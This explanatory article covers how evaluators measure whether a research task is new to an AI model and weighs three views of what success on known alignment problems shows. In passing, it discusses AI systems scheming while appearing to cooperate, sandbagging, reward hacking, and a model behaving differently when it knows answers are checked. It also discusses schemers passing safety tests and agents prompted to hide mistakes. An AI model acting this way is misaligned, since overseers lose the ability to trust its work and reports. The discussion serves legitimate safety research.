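# Measuring how new a task is to an AI model when testing automated research

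## What it means for a task to be new to a model

In automated AI research, AI systems do part or all of the work of proposing ideas about AI, writing the code for experiments, running them and interpreting the results. AI companies and outside evaluators give these systems research tasks to find out how much of the work the systems could take over. Some of the tasks come from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. A good score on such a task is hard to interpret if the answer was already in the text the system learned from. Task novelty is how far a task, its solution and the methods it needs are from what is in that text.

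### Training data and the training cutoff

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer runs text through the model in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters so that the predictions fit the text a little better. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes how training usually proceeds in phases, each starting from the parameters produced by the last. The first phase, pretraining, uses a massive, diverse collection of text. Midtraining then uses more specialised material, such as code, mathematics and worked instructions, mixed with some of the general text. Finally, post-training shapes how the model responds to users, with a data set that is often orders of magnitude smaller. Midtraining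 is now widespread in leading systems, according to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

Post-training itself has several stages. Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public, first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score. The training corpus is all the text and other data used in any phase of training.

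The training cutoff is the date after which the developer collected little or nothing for the corpus. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. For two earlier models, Anthropic stated only that their knowledge was "most extensive and reliable" up to March 2025, so their training data may include some later material. Llamaha, a third-party checklist, lists two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reliable knowledge ending in August 2025 and training data in January 2026. If that is right, a task from October 2025 comes after the model's reliable knowledge ends but could still be in its training data.

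Later training phases make it even harder to tell what a model has seen, because a developer can gather or write post-training data long after the pretraining text, and that data can include test material. A training corpus is contaminated if it contains a test task, its answer or a close copy of either. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's data for items from several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a common way of scoring. In the reinforcement-learning data, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. (The team has since fixed the error.) A search of only the pretraining text could not have found those copies.

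### What evaluators test

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: thinking up and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and assembling data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Automation may affect one or all of these. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) uses the term "vibe researching" for work in which a person supplies the question and checks quality while AI agents (language models that can use tools over many steps) carry out most of the rest. In full "auto research", the agents also choose the question, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for the result. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, each rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement).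 The list is long partly to stop forecasters from extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure.

Chan and colleagues point out that existing tests concentrate on software engineering and largely neglect the choice of ideas. The tasks are also tidier than real work. The nonprofit evaluator METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both agents and human test-takers. But most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or an existing code base, as METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

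In a scored task, a program or fixed metric quickly measures success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many examples, including MLE-Bench, where agents enter 75 data-science competitions, and PostTrainBench, where they train small language models to do better on question-answering tests. In an open-ended task, people have to judge success, or success becomes clear only much later. Examples include deciding what evidence would settle a research question, and recognising that an approach has failed and starting again. METR's latest survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some open-ended tasks. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI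 evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs.

Human judgment is slow and noisy. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Some evaluators therefore have another language model judge the work against a fixed rubric. They can then treat an open-ended task like a scored one, but they have to trust the rubric.

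Whether a task can be scored automatically is separate from whether it is new. A program can time code that nobody has written before, while an essay on an old controversy still needs a human reader. In practice, though, scored tasks tend to be more familiar to models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that tasks with checkable answers are natural targets for reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore supplement the training corpus with a lot of practice on scored tasks, but have no equally easy way to do this for open-ended ones. Alignment research includes both kinds of task. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of it are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so humans and agents could both miss an error.

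### Five levels of familiarity

A task can appear word for word in a model's training data, be unlike anything in it, or fall into one of several cases in between. The task "reduce sycophancy in a small model" can illustrate these cases. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to follow the user's stated view even when that view is wrong. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that some models would agree with a plainly false sum if the user did. They reduced this tendency by training the models further on artificial examples, made from public language tasks, that encouraged a model to keep its answer regardless of the user's opinion.

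Three years later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave a similar assignment to automated alignment researchers (AARs) in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). AARs are AI agents that propose, run and assess alignment experiments with little human help. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and their target was Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the resulting model was scored on a set of sycophancy benchmarks.

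| Level | What the training corpus contains | "Reduce sycophancy in a small model" at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The task word for word, perhaps with its answer | A future model's corpus includes the code and benchmarks that Chen and colleagues released |
| Paraphrase | The same task in other words | The corpus includes a tutorial that sets the same exercise with a different small model |
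| Published solution | A method that works on the problem, though not this wording of the task | The corpus includes the recipe of Wei and colleagues |
| Standard method | Techniques in routine use on similar problems | The corpus explains how to train a model on examples of good behaviour, but nobody has yet tried this on sycophancy |
| Field only | The subject and its vocabulary, with no method known to work | The assignment concerns questions on which no human can check who is right, the user or the model |

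Simple text searches find exact copies of a test item but miss paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. For example, one problem in the programming benchmark MBPP asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's training corpus contains a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different internal procedure. They searched all of the post-training data but only 1% of the pretraining data, and still found semantic duplicates for every MBPP problem and about 76% of the problems from the competition site CodeForces.

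For a research task, the published solution is the more troublesome case because the solution is a method, and a paper can reveal most of it without sharing a sentence with the tester's instructions. A contamination test that compares wording may therefore miss it. Exam questions are easier to check because the answer is a short string that is either in the corpus or not.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues belongs at this level. Of the methods that the AARs proposed for sycophancy, 98% had the target model generate non-sycophantic answers and then trained it on them, which builds on the 2023 recipe. With all their usual resources, the AARs closed between 23% and 29% of the gap between the target model's initial score and a perfect one, depending on the comparison. Familiarity at this level provides a direction but leaves substantial work to do. In this experiment, someone still had to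 choose the data and the training objective, and to find a version that improved several benchmarks at once without damaging other abilities.

Power seeking, another failure in the same study, illustrates reliance on a standard method. For this failure, 95% of the proposals used preference optimisation, mostly DPO, which developers apply to many kinds of behaviour. For the field-only level, Chen and colleagues point to problems outside their study. One is scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Another is getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can verify the report. Researchers have published many proposals for both problems, but neither has an agreed benchmark that an agent could use to tell whether it had succeeded.

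A task's level depends on the model as well as the task. Claude Opus 3's training cutoff is August 2023, the month Wei and colleagues released their paper, so the sycophancy assignment may have been a matter of standard methods for that model. The paper was more than two years old at Claude Opus 4.8's cutoff.

### New to the model and new to humanity

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) calls an idea psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, no one has had it before. Everything historically new is also psychologically new. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to her, although Shakespeare had it first. Boden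 adds that we would credit the girl less if someone had talked around the topic with her and mentioned one or more of the key ideas. This qualification fits language models well, because a training corpus that contains a paraphrase or a standard method provides the same kind of hint.

An open alignment problem is new both to the model and to people, because a solution that no one has found cannot be in any training data. Most test tasks are new only to the model. A post-cutoff task is one whose source first appeared after the model's training cutoff, and an unpublished task is one whose source or solution has never been public. In either case, some people already know the answer, and evaluators usually need them to grade the work. Scored tasks partly remove this need, because evaluators can use a metric such as training speed to recognize a result that beats the best human one.

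Task novelty also differs from output novelty, which is how far a model's idea or method is from earlier work. An agent may apply a textbook technique to a problem nobody has posed before, or solve a familiar problem in an unusual new way. Chen and colleagues made two agents discard any proposal that a judging model rated too conventional. The winning sycophancy method became more novel on that model's scale, but the task was as familiar as before.

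Boden's terms can cause confusion here because researchers have also applied them to outputs. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent's idea psychologically novel if it does not repeat an earlier attempt in the same run, and historically novel if the model's written reasoning does not attribute it to an outside source. Neither criterion measures how new the task was, and the second is much weaker than Boden's because a model can reproduce a known idea without citing it.

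### What an agent can look up

Many research agents can search the web as they work, so they can draw on more than their training data. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that came across the test itself while searching. Some search results only pointed to the benchmark's files, others contained a question or the passage it was based on, and the worst contained a question together with its answer. Answers could be retrieved for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions. The estimated effect on total scores was at most 4%, but this assumes that the questions with leaks were as hard as those without.

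Reading earlier work is part of research, so an AAR that looks up the 2023 sycophancy paper is doing what a competent human would do. But reading the paper changes what the AAR's success can show. If the paper appeared after the model's training cutoff, opening it moves the task from "standard method" to "published solution" during the test. How new a task is to an agent therefore depends on the training corpus, the files the evaluator supplies and every page the agent can open during the run.

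Removing web access does not by itself make a task new to a model. When Chen and colleagues removed internet access from their sycophancy agents, the score did not detectably fall, while removing the literature survey at the start of each run lowered it by nearly nine percentage points. Each condition was run only once, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the agents being able to get the solution from the survey or from training. Kirgis and colleagues instead left the web open and chose research questions from papers that were not yet public, so that the agents could not find the original findings online.

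### From known problems to unsolved ones

Evaluators usually test a system to predict how it would do on problems that nobody has solved. On all seven alignment failures for which Chen and colleagues collected human proposals, the best AAR method beat the best idea from a pool of 28 experienced researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The question is whether results like this one carry over to open alignment research, for example whether agents that do well on sycophancy would also make headway on scalable oversight.

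Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts performance on the work one cares about. The idea comes from psychological testing, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats it as one aspect of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers intend it to measure. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames the question as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence of construct validity.

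To estimate predictive validity, one needs a test score for each of several AI systems and a measure of how well each system later did on the real work. The stronger the correlation between the two, the better the test predicts. The measure of later work is harder to get. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to establish how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For an open alignment problem, there may be no agreed measure of success for years.

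As a fallback, researchers can use scores on some benchmarks to predict scores on others. Zhu did this with twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations and found an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks. But a single general factor accounted for most of what the benchmarks had in common, and a model's release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. Because newer models do better on nearly everything, scores on well-studied problems could correlate with later success on open ones even if the well-studied problems did not test how a particular model handles unfamiliar work. Comparing models released at similar times would give stronger evidence, as would giving one model tasks of similar difficulty but different familiarity.

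## Three views of what success on known problems shows

Suppose an agent does well on the sycophancy assignment. One reader concludes that it is a capable researcher and would probably make progress on scalable oversight too. Another thinks it has mostly learned the existing work on sycophancy. A third notes that a program can score sycophancy, and doubts that success here is much evidence about problems without such a program.

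Three broader views underlie these readings. The transfer view is that skill at well-studied problems carries over to open ones. The familiarity view is that an agent's success depends on how close the task is to its training data. The verification view is that the main obstacle, whether or not the problem is new, is that people often cannot tell good alignment research from bad. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and some of the best arguments for one come from people who lean towards another.

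### The transfer view

Much research applies existing methods to new questions. One example of empirical alignment research in Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is the finding by Betley and colleagues that language models become notably misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The study used routine methods, fine-tuning a model and then questioning it, but the choice of data and of what to look for afterwards was new. An agent that knows the field's methods and can easily try many combinations might find results of this kind without inventing anything fundamental. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts mainly by doing much more empirical work "of the broad kind that we're already doing".

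The transfer view also relies on research skills being general. Scored tasks give an agent practice in finding bugs, choosing the next experiment and noticing when a result is too good to be true, and unscored research needs the same skills. Carlsmith describes one way this could work, in which developers train AI systems in areas with clear metrics until the systems' general abilities are good enough for areas without such metrics. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the similar suggestion that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks would also improve performance on tasks that people find hard to supervise.

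Less depends on transfer if researchers can turn open-ended work into scored work. Carlsmith calls research "number-go-up" when the main question is whether a "crisp, quantitative metric" improved. His standard example is how well a model predicts internet text. Capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able, has many such metrics, and some alignment research has them too. For example, researchers can try to lower a model's rate of sycophancy or reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). They can also try to improve weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns to do better than the weaker supervisor that trains it.

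*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous author frmsaul (2026), calls for a large benchmark of tasks like these. Candidates include auditing games, in which an agent looks for a flaw planted in a model, and challenges to make a model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safety training. Because anyone can check the final score, people could delegate such tasks even to an AI they do not trust. The benchmark would help researchers decide which model to use for which task and notice sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. It would also give AI companies a public ranking to compete on, as they already do on capabilities.

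On this view, success on known problems is good evidence that agents will be useful on open ones, because agents already do well on scored alignment problems, open problems mostly need the same methods and skills, and researchers can convert many of the exceptions into scored tasks.

Both writers accept limits to this. Frmsaul says that people would still have to decide which metrics are worth improving, and that some questions are hard to turn into metrics, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. The benchmark is meant partly to free human researchers for that work. Carlsmith warns that skills may not transfer well enough until developers build much more powerful systems. Those systems would be more likely to scheme, or pursue a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate.

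The unconverted part also limits how much faster research can go. An essay accompanying the paper by Kirgis and colleagues, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, makes this point with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If agents speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If agents do half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole project goes about twice as fast. If they do 90% of the work a hundred times faster, it goes only about nine times as fast. So even with a long list of convertible tasks, the transfer view holds only if there are very few exceptions or if success really does transfer to them.

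### The familiarity view

Agents might do well on known problems simply because their training included a lot of similar material. Carlsmith observes that AI systems are generally much better at tasks on which developers have made a specific effort, for example by building suitable tools or working out the details of reinforcement learning for that task. He also points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to learn from and few experts to give feedback. Carlsmith treats both as practical obstacles that more time and money could reduce. Someone who holds the familiarity view would take them as signs that AI systems' ability comes from examples and practice, and is weaker where these are scarce.

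Feng and Liu include "brittleness on novel tasks" among eight technical limitations of research agents. They also discuss Zhang's analysis of social-science research, in which Zhang concluded that agents are good at speed, coverage and methodological support but struggle with theoretical originality and tacit knowledge of a field. The difficulty with tacit knowledge fits the familiarity view well, because researchers seldom write down why they dropped an idea or distrusted a result, so little of this reasoning can enter a training corpus.

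Language models do seem to have some skills, such as writing well, that nobody could have taught them with an automatic score. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably, so developers can train models on human feedback or on a model's critique of its own drafts. They think practice on similar tasks explains this ability better than transfer from unrelated tasks does. They use this point to support the verification view, but it supports the familiarity view just as much.

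The full argument is that scores on well-studied alignment problems overstate how useful agents will be on unsolved ones, because agents are most reliable on tasks that resemble their training data. That data includes papers, code and tutorials about the well-studied problems. Unsolved problems resemble it less, and it cannot contain their solutions. The overstatement is worst for the problems that most need new ideas.

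This view is more pessimistic the more steeply reliability declines. In a strict version, an agent fails whenever the corpus lacks a published solution. In a milder version, reliability falls gradually from tasks with a published solution, to those that need only standard methods, to those where no method is known to work. If the milder version is right, automated alignment researchers would still be useful on problems one step beyond the literature. Many such steps could add up to a lot of progress if later agents can read or train on each new result.

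One weakness of the familiarity view is that critics can stretch "resemblance" to fit any outcome. They can usually find something similar in a corpus of trillions of words when an agent succeeds, and call the task unfamiliar when it fails. For example, Carlsmith remarked that leading models were already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. This seems to favour transfer, because philosophy rarely has agreed answers, but a critic can point to more than two thousand years of published philosophical arguments. The familiarity view is testable only if someone measures familiarity before seeing the agent's score.

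Problems that nobody has solved are often hard as well as unfamiliar, and human researchers do worse on them too, so we would expect lower scores on open problems than on textbook ones under any of the three views. The drop supports the familiarity view in particular only if it remains after controlling for difficulty.

### The verification view

A problem can be entirely new and still have an answer that people can check. Carlsmith's example is Einstein's work on relativity, a conceptual breakthrough that physicists could assess through its mathematics and predictions. He therefore classifies research by how people evaluate it, not by how original it is.

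Carlsmith distinguishes number-go-up research from "normal science", which has no single metric but in which researchers can test ideas with experiments or mathematical proofs. Biologists, for example, argue about what a result means, then run another experiment. Much empirical alignment research is normal science, with the advantage that researchers can run many experiments at computer speed and look inside the system they are studying. In "conceptual research", no experiment or proof is available when people need to judge an idea, so they have to assess it by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, long-range forecasting, and alignment work such as describing how a future system might become dangerous. He considers humanity's record of judging such work fairly weak, because experts in these areas disagree for so long.

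Anthropic's alignment blog gives two more examples of safety research without verifiable rewards. One is forecasting risks from AI systems that do not exist yet. The other is detecting deception, which requires researchers to work out what a model believes and intends.

On this view, an agent that succeeds on sycophancy has shown what it can do when a score is available to guide it. Whether the problem was new to the agent matters much less.

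### Hard-to-supervise research and the single decision

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, contains the most detailed argument for the verification view. It concerns a plan for handing alignment research over to AI in stages. Copies of one generation of agent work with human researchers on aligning the next. Together they ultimately produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor. With each generation, people delegate more of the research.

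The paper assumes that the first agent is not scheming and sets aside the familiar worries that agents will sabotage the research or that nobody will find a solution. It argues that the plan could still fail because well-behaved agents might produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

Their argument starts with the work an assessment requires, some of which consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if people tend to misjudge the results in a consistent way. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because few people could write down exact rules for it, but it is easy to supervise because almost everyone gets the answer right. Deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one is also fuzzy, and experts may all be wrong about it in the same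 way, which would make it hard to supervise.

One such task is working out what the measurements mean. Developers cannot safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty or studies of smaller models deliberately made misaligned, and then judge how far the results apply to the system they care about.

Another is combining evidence whose errors may be related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming, that all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. To illustrate the danger with invented numbers, suppose each paper reports a test that always clears an honest agent and misses a schemer half the time, and that all ten tests find nothing. If the tests are independent, a schemer would pass all of them with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Starting from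 even odds, the probability that the agent is scheming also falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every test would clear a schemer, a schemer would pass all ten with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 10.1%. The probability that the agent is scheming is then 0.101/1.101, or about 9%, which is roughly ninety times higher than if the tests were independent, even though every paper reported its own result correctly.

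Human researchers make these mistakes too. The authors give several reasons why mistakes in AI-generated research would be harder to catch:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might, for instance, name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.
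- Copies of an agent share parameters and training data, so their errors are likely to be more alike than those of separate human researchers.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between results become harder to trace.
- The correct solution for a very capable AI might depend on arguments that no human can follow.

In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, and the delay did no great harm. A safety assessment, however, ends in a single decision about whether to deploy a system. If the assessment is too optimistic, the developer may release a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error, and may not get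 a chance to try again.

Griffin, a colleague at the institute, explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) why capabilities research mostly avoids this problem. There is often a trade-off between getting direct feedback and getting it safely. A developer who wants an AI that makes money can have it trade with a virtual wallet, then with a real one, and eventually let it try to raise a company's value. Each step is more informative and riskier, but a failure is usually survivable. Whether a research idea is good is a vague question, but the answer eventually affects benchmark results. The most direct test of a superintelligent AI's alignment would be to deploy it and see whether a catastrophe follows. The safe alternatives may not measure the right thing, especially if they amount to asking people whether the research looks good.

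Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must perform hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time, and that human approval alone cannot train them to do so. One of the two ways forward they see is to train agents on an easier, related task and rely on generalisation. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design a better one. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent will not learn to measure it either, and nobody can confirm that the skill has transferred without some way to judge the new test.

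The other possibility is scalable oversight, such as debate, in which two AIs argue about a claim so that a human judge only has to settle a narrow point. The authors doubt that this is enough, because some of the narrower points will still require judgement. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated. *Automation collapse* reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. If agents write a safety algorithm and people check it only by experiment, the algorithm may run into the same obstacles as one that people wrote. A plan that avoids this also makes people responsible for checking the agents' arguments.

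Bowkis and colleagues address newness by considering whether an agent's performance will hold up when it moves from training to real use. They find this "less concerning" than the lack of a reliable check, because techniques such as online learning, in which a model keeps training on the new data it encounters, can narrow the gap. This is the clearest disagreement with the familiarity view. One objection is that online learning also needs a signal of what counts as good work. If a task is both new and hard to judge, the lack of a reliable check may also keep online learning from narrowing the gap.

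Carlsmith is more hopeful about evaluation. The immediate goal is an AI that matches top human experts, and experts already judge one another's work at that level. Anyone who thinks humans could eventually solve alignment unaided must believe humans can recognise a good solution. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to improve evaluation in fields such as biology, and alignment researchers could use the same methods. Agents could begin with empirical alignment research, where checks are better, and use it to develop ways of evaluating conceptual research.

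Carlsmith qualifies the first of these points by noting that we usually have reason to think a human colleague is honestly trying to get things right, but may not have such reason with an AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he also agrees that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. One commenter there objects that even normal science depends heavily on conceptual progress. If so, the part of alignment research that agents can do under good supervision may be smaller than Carlsmith's categories suggest.

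### What each view predicts

Tasks can be known or new to the model, and scored or open-ended, which gives four cases.

| Case | Example | Transfer view | Familiarity view | Verification view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and scored | Reduce sycophancy on public benchmarks | Success, thanks to general research skill | Success, thanks to similar material in the corpus | Success, because the agent can use the score to improve |
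| New and scored | Find a hidden goal that evaluators have just trained into a model by an unpublished method | Success, perhaps after more attempts | Clearly worse than on known tasks of equal difficulty | Success, given enough attempts |
| Known and open-ended | Assess the published arguments for and against debate as a form of oversight | Good work | Good work, because the corpus contains the main arguments | Convincing work, with hidden errors wherever human judgement is unreliable |
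| New and open-ended | Judge whether a new safety technique will still work on much stronger models | Useful work that improves as scores on known problems rise | Poor or derivative work | Convincing work that nobody can safely rely on |

All three views predict success on known, scored tasks, so more such successes cannot settle the disagreement. Chen and colleagues, who tested automated alignment researchers on tasks of this kind, acknowledge that their results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Failures on new, open-ended tasks would count against the transfer view, but they would not show whether the model failed because the tasks were new or because there was no check on its results.

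The two mixed cases are more informative. If agents did as well on new, scored tasks as on known ones of equal difficulty, that would be strong evidence against the familiarity view. Reliable work on known, open-ended tasks that people are bad at judging would be strong evidence against the verification view. The second test is harder to run because, under the verification view, work with well-hidden errors would also get high grades from human reviewers, so evaluators need an independent way to know the right answer.

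Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test supervision. Non-experts could supervise tasks that only experts can judge well, with the experts checking the outcome afterwards. Or evaluators could use research completed after the model's training cutoff. Carlsmith proposes something similar with recent results in string theory. So even someone who thinks newness is not the main obstacle needs tasks that are new to the model, because an agent that remembers the answer is no use for testing supervision.

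### Questions that evidence could settle

If difficulty and the scoring method stay the same, a steep fall in reliability as tasks move away from the training corpus would favour the familiarity view, while no fall would suggest that newness to the model matters little, at least over the range of tasks tested.

It also matters whether getting better at scored tasks makes an agent better at unscored ones. Carlsmith describes a way to study this with problems of increasing difficulty. Researchers who can grade physics problems at levels one and two, but not at level three, could train a model on level one and test it on level two. Good results would be some evidence that the model would also do well on level three. This evidence is weaker if the model deliberately behaves differently when it knows people can check its answers.

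It is also unclear how much alignment research people can turn into scored tasks without losing what they wanted to measure. If they can do this for nearly all of it, they won't need to rely much on transfer or human judgement. But a metric can improve while the underlying problem does not, and this risk grows once agents design the metrics as well as optimise them.

The verification view depends on how often reviewers miss serious errors, and on whether they miss more in agents' work than in human researchers' work. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring part of this by having one team prompt an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Planted mistakes may differ from the ones agents make unprompted, so the experiment would give only a rough estimate.

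Griffin thinks the main question is whether alignment researchers can find tasks with feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct. That depends partly on how much researchers can learn about superhuman models from experiments on today's models. If abilities grow in small steps, researchers can reasonably test methods for each generation of models on the previous one. After a sudden jump, they would have to rely on methods they had tried only on much weaker systems.

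## Testing whether a task was in the training data

To test the familiarity view, evaluators need to measure how close a task is to a model's training corpus. A first step is to check the corpus for contamination. Evaluators can search the corpus if they have access to it. Otherwise, they must infer what it contained from the probabilities the model assigns to a text or from its replies to prompts.

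| Test | What the evaluator needs | Levels of familiarity it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Search for shared word sequences | The training corpus | Exact text |
| Search for similar meanings | The training corpus, or a sample of it | Exact text, paraphrase, and a published solution if the evaluator knows what to search for |
| Membership inference | The probability that the model gives to each token of the text | Exact text, and paraphrase more weakly |
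| Order test | The same probabilities, for a whole benchmark | Exact text, if the corpus has the items in their published order |
| Prompting | The model's replies | Exact text, and sometimes a published solution |

None of these tests detects familiarity at the two lowest levels, where the training data contains only standard methods or only the field's vocabulary. This hardly matters for standard methods, since evaluators can assume that any recent model's training data includes techniques in routine use.

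### Searching the corpus

The usual search breaks a text into n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens (the fragments that a language model reads and predicts), and looks each one up in the corpus. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, used this method to find texts that Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, had not seen. For each candidate they computed

η = (13-grams of the text that occur in the corpus) / (all 13-grams of the text)

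and accepted the text as unseen only if η was below 20%. MIMIR, an earlier collection for the same purpose, allowed up to 80%, so the corpus could have contained most of an "unseen" text.

Small changes in wording can cause a search for matching 13-grams to miss a copied sentence. A sentence of 20 tokens has eight 13-grams, and all eight include the tenth token, so replacing that token can remove every match.

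To find paraphrases, Spiesberger and colleagues used a model to convert every benchmark item and every text in their sample of the corpus into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each item, they retrieved the texts with the most similar embeddings, then had a language model judge a sample of these matches. This last step is necessary because texts with similar embeddings can describe different tasks. For the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, most of the close matches that were not copies were far easier puzzles of the same type.

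Developers often delete exact copies of test items before training. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this leaves a lot behind, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the question, and text by other models that contains the same information. This material may be all an agent needs for a research task. For example, deleting the 2023 sycophancy paper from a corpus could still leave dozens of summaries of its method.

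The main limitation of corpus search is that few developers publish their training data. When they don't, outsiders depend on the developer's own search. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) points out that these searches can fail because of software bugs or cover only some benchmarks, and that several models have been released without a contamination study.

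### Membership inference from token probabilities

A language model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for the texts in the training data, so unusually high probabilities may be a sign that the model was trained on a text. But a model also gives high probabilities to text that is easy to predict, such as a list of the months in order, even if that particular text wasn't in its training data.

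*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a test called Min-K% Prob, which uses only the least probable tokens. The hypothesis is that an unseen text usually has a few words that the model finds very improbable, while a text from the corpus has fewer of them. The evaluator computes the log probability of every token, selects the K% of tokens with the lowest values, and averages them:

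Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the selected tokens, and E is the number of them. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the evaluator classifies the text as seen. Suppose a model gives the five tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.02, 0.7 and 0.05. With K set to 40, the test uses the two lowest, 0.02 and 0.05, and the average of their natural logarithms is about −3.5. If those two had been 0.3 and 0.4, the average would have been about −1.1, which is more likely to be above the threshold.

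ReCaLL (relative conditional log-likelihood) measures how a text's log-likelihood, the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, changes when the evaluator puts a passage the model has not seen in front of the text. It divides the log-likelihood with the passage by the log-likelihood without it. A higher ratio suggests that the text was in the training data, because the passage is expected to disturb the model's predictions more for text it was trained on. If the passage lowers one text's log-likelihood from −100 to −130 and another's from −150 to −156, the ratios are 1.3 and 1.04, so the first text is more likely to have been in the training data.

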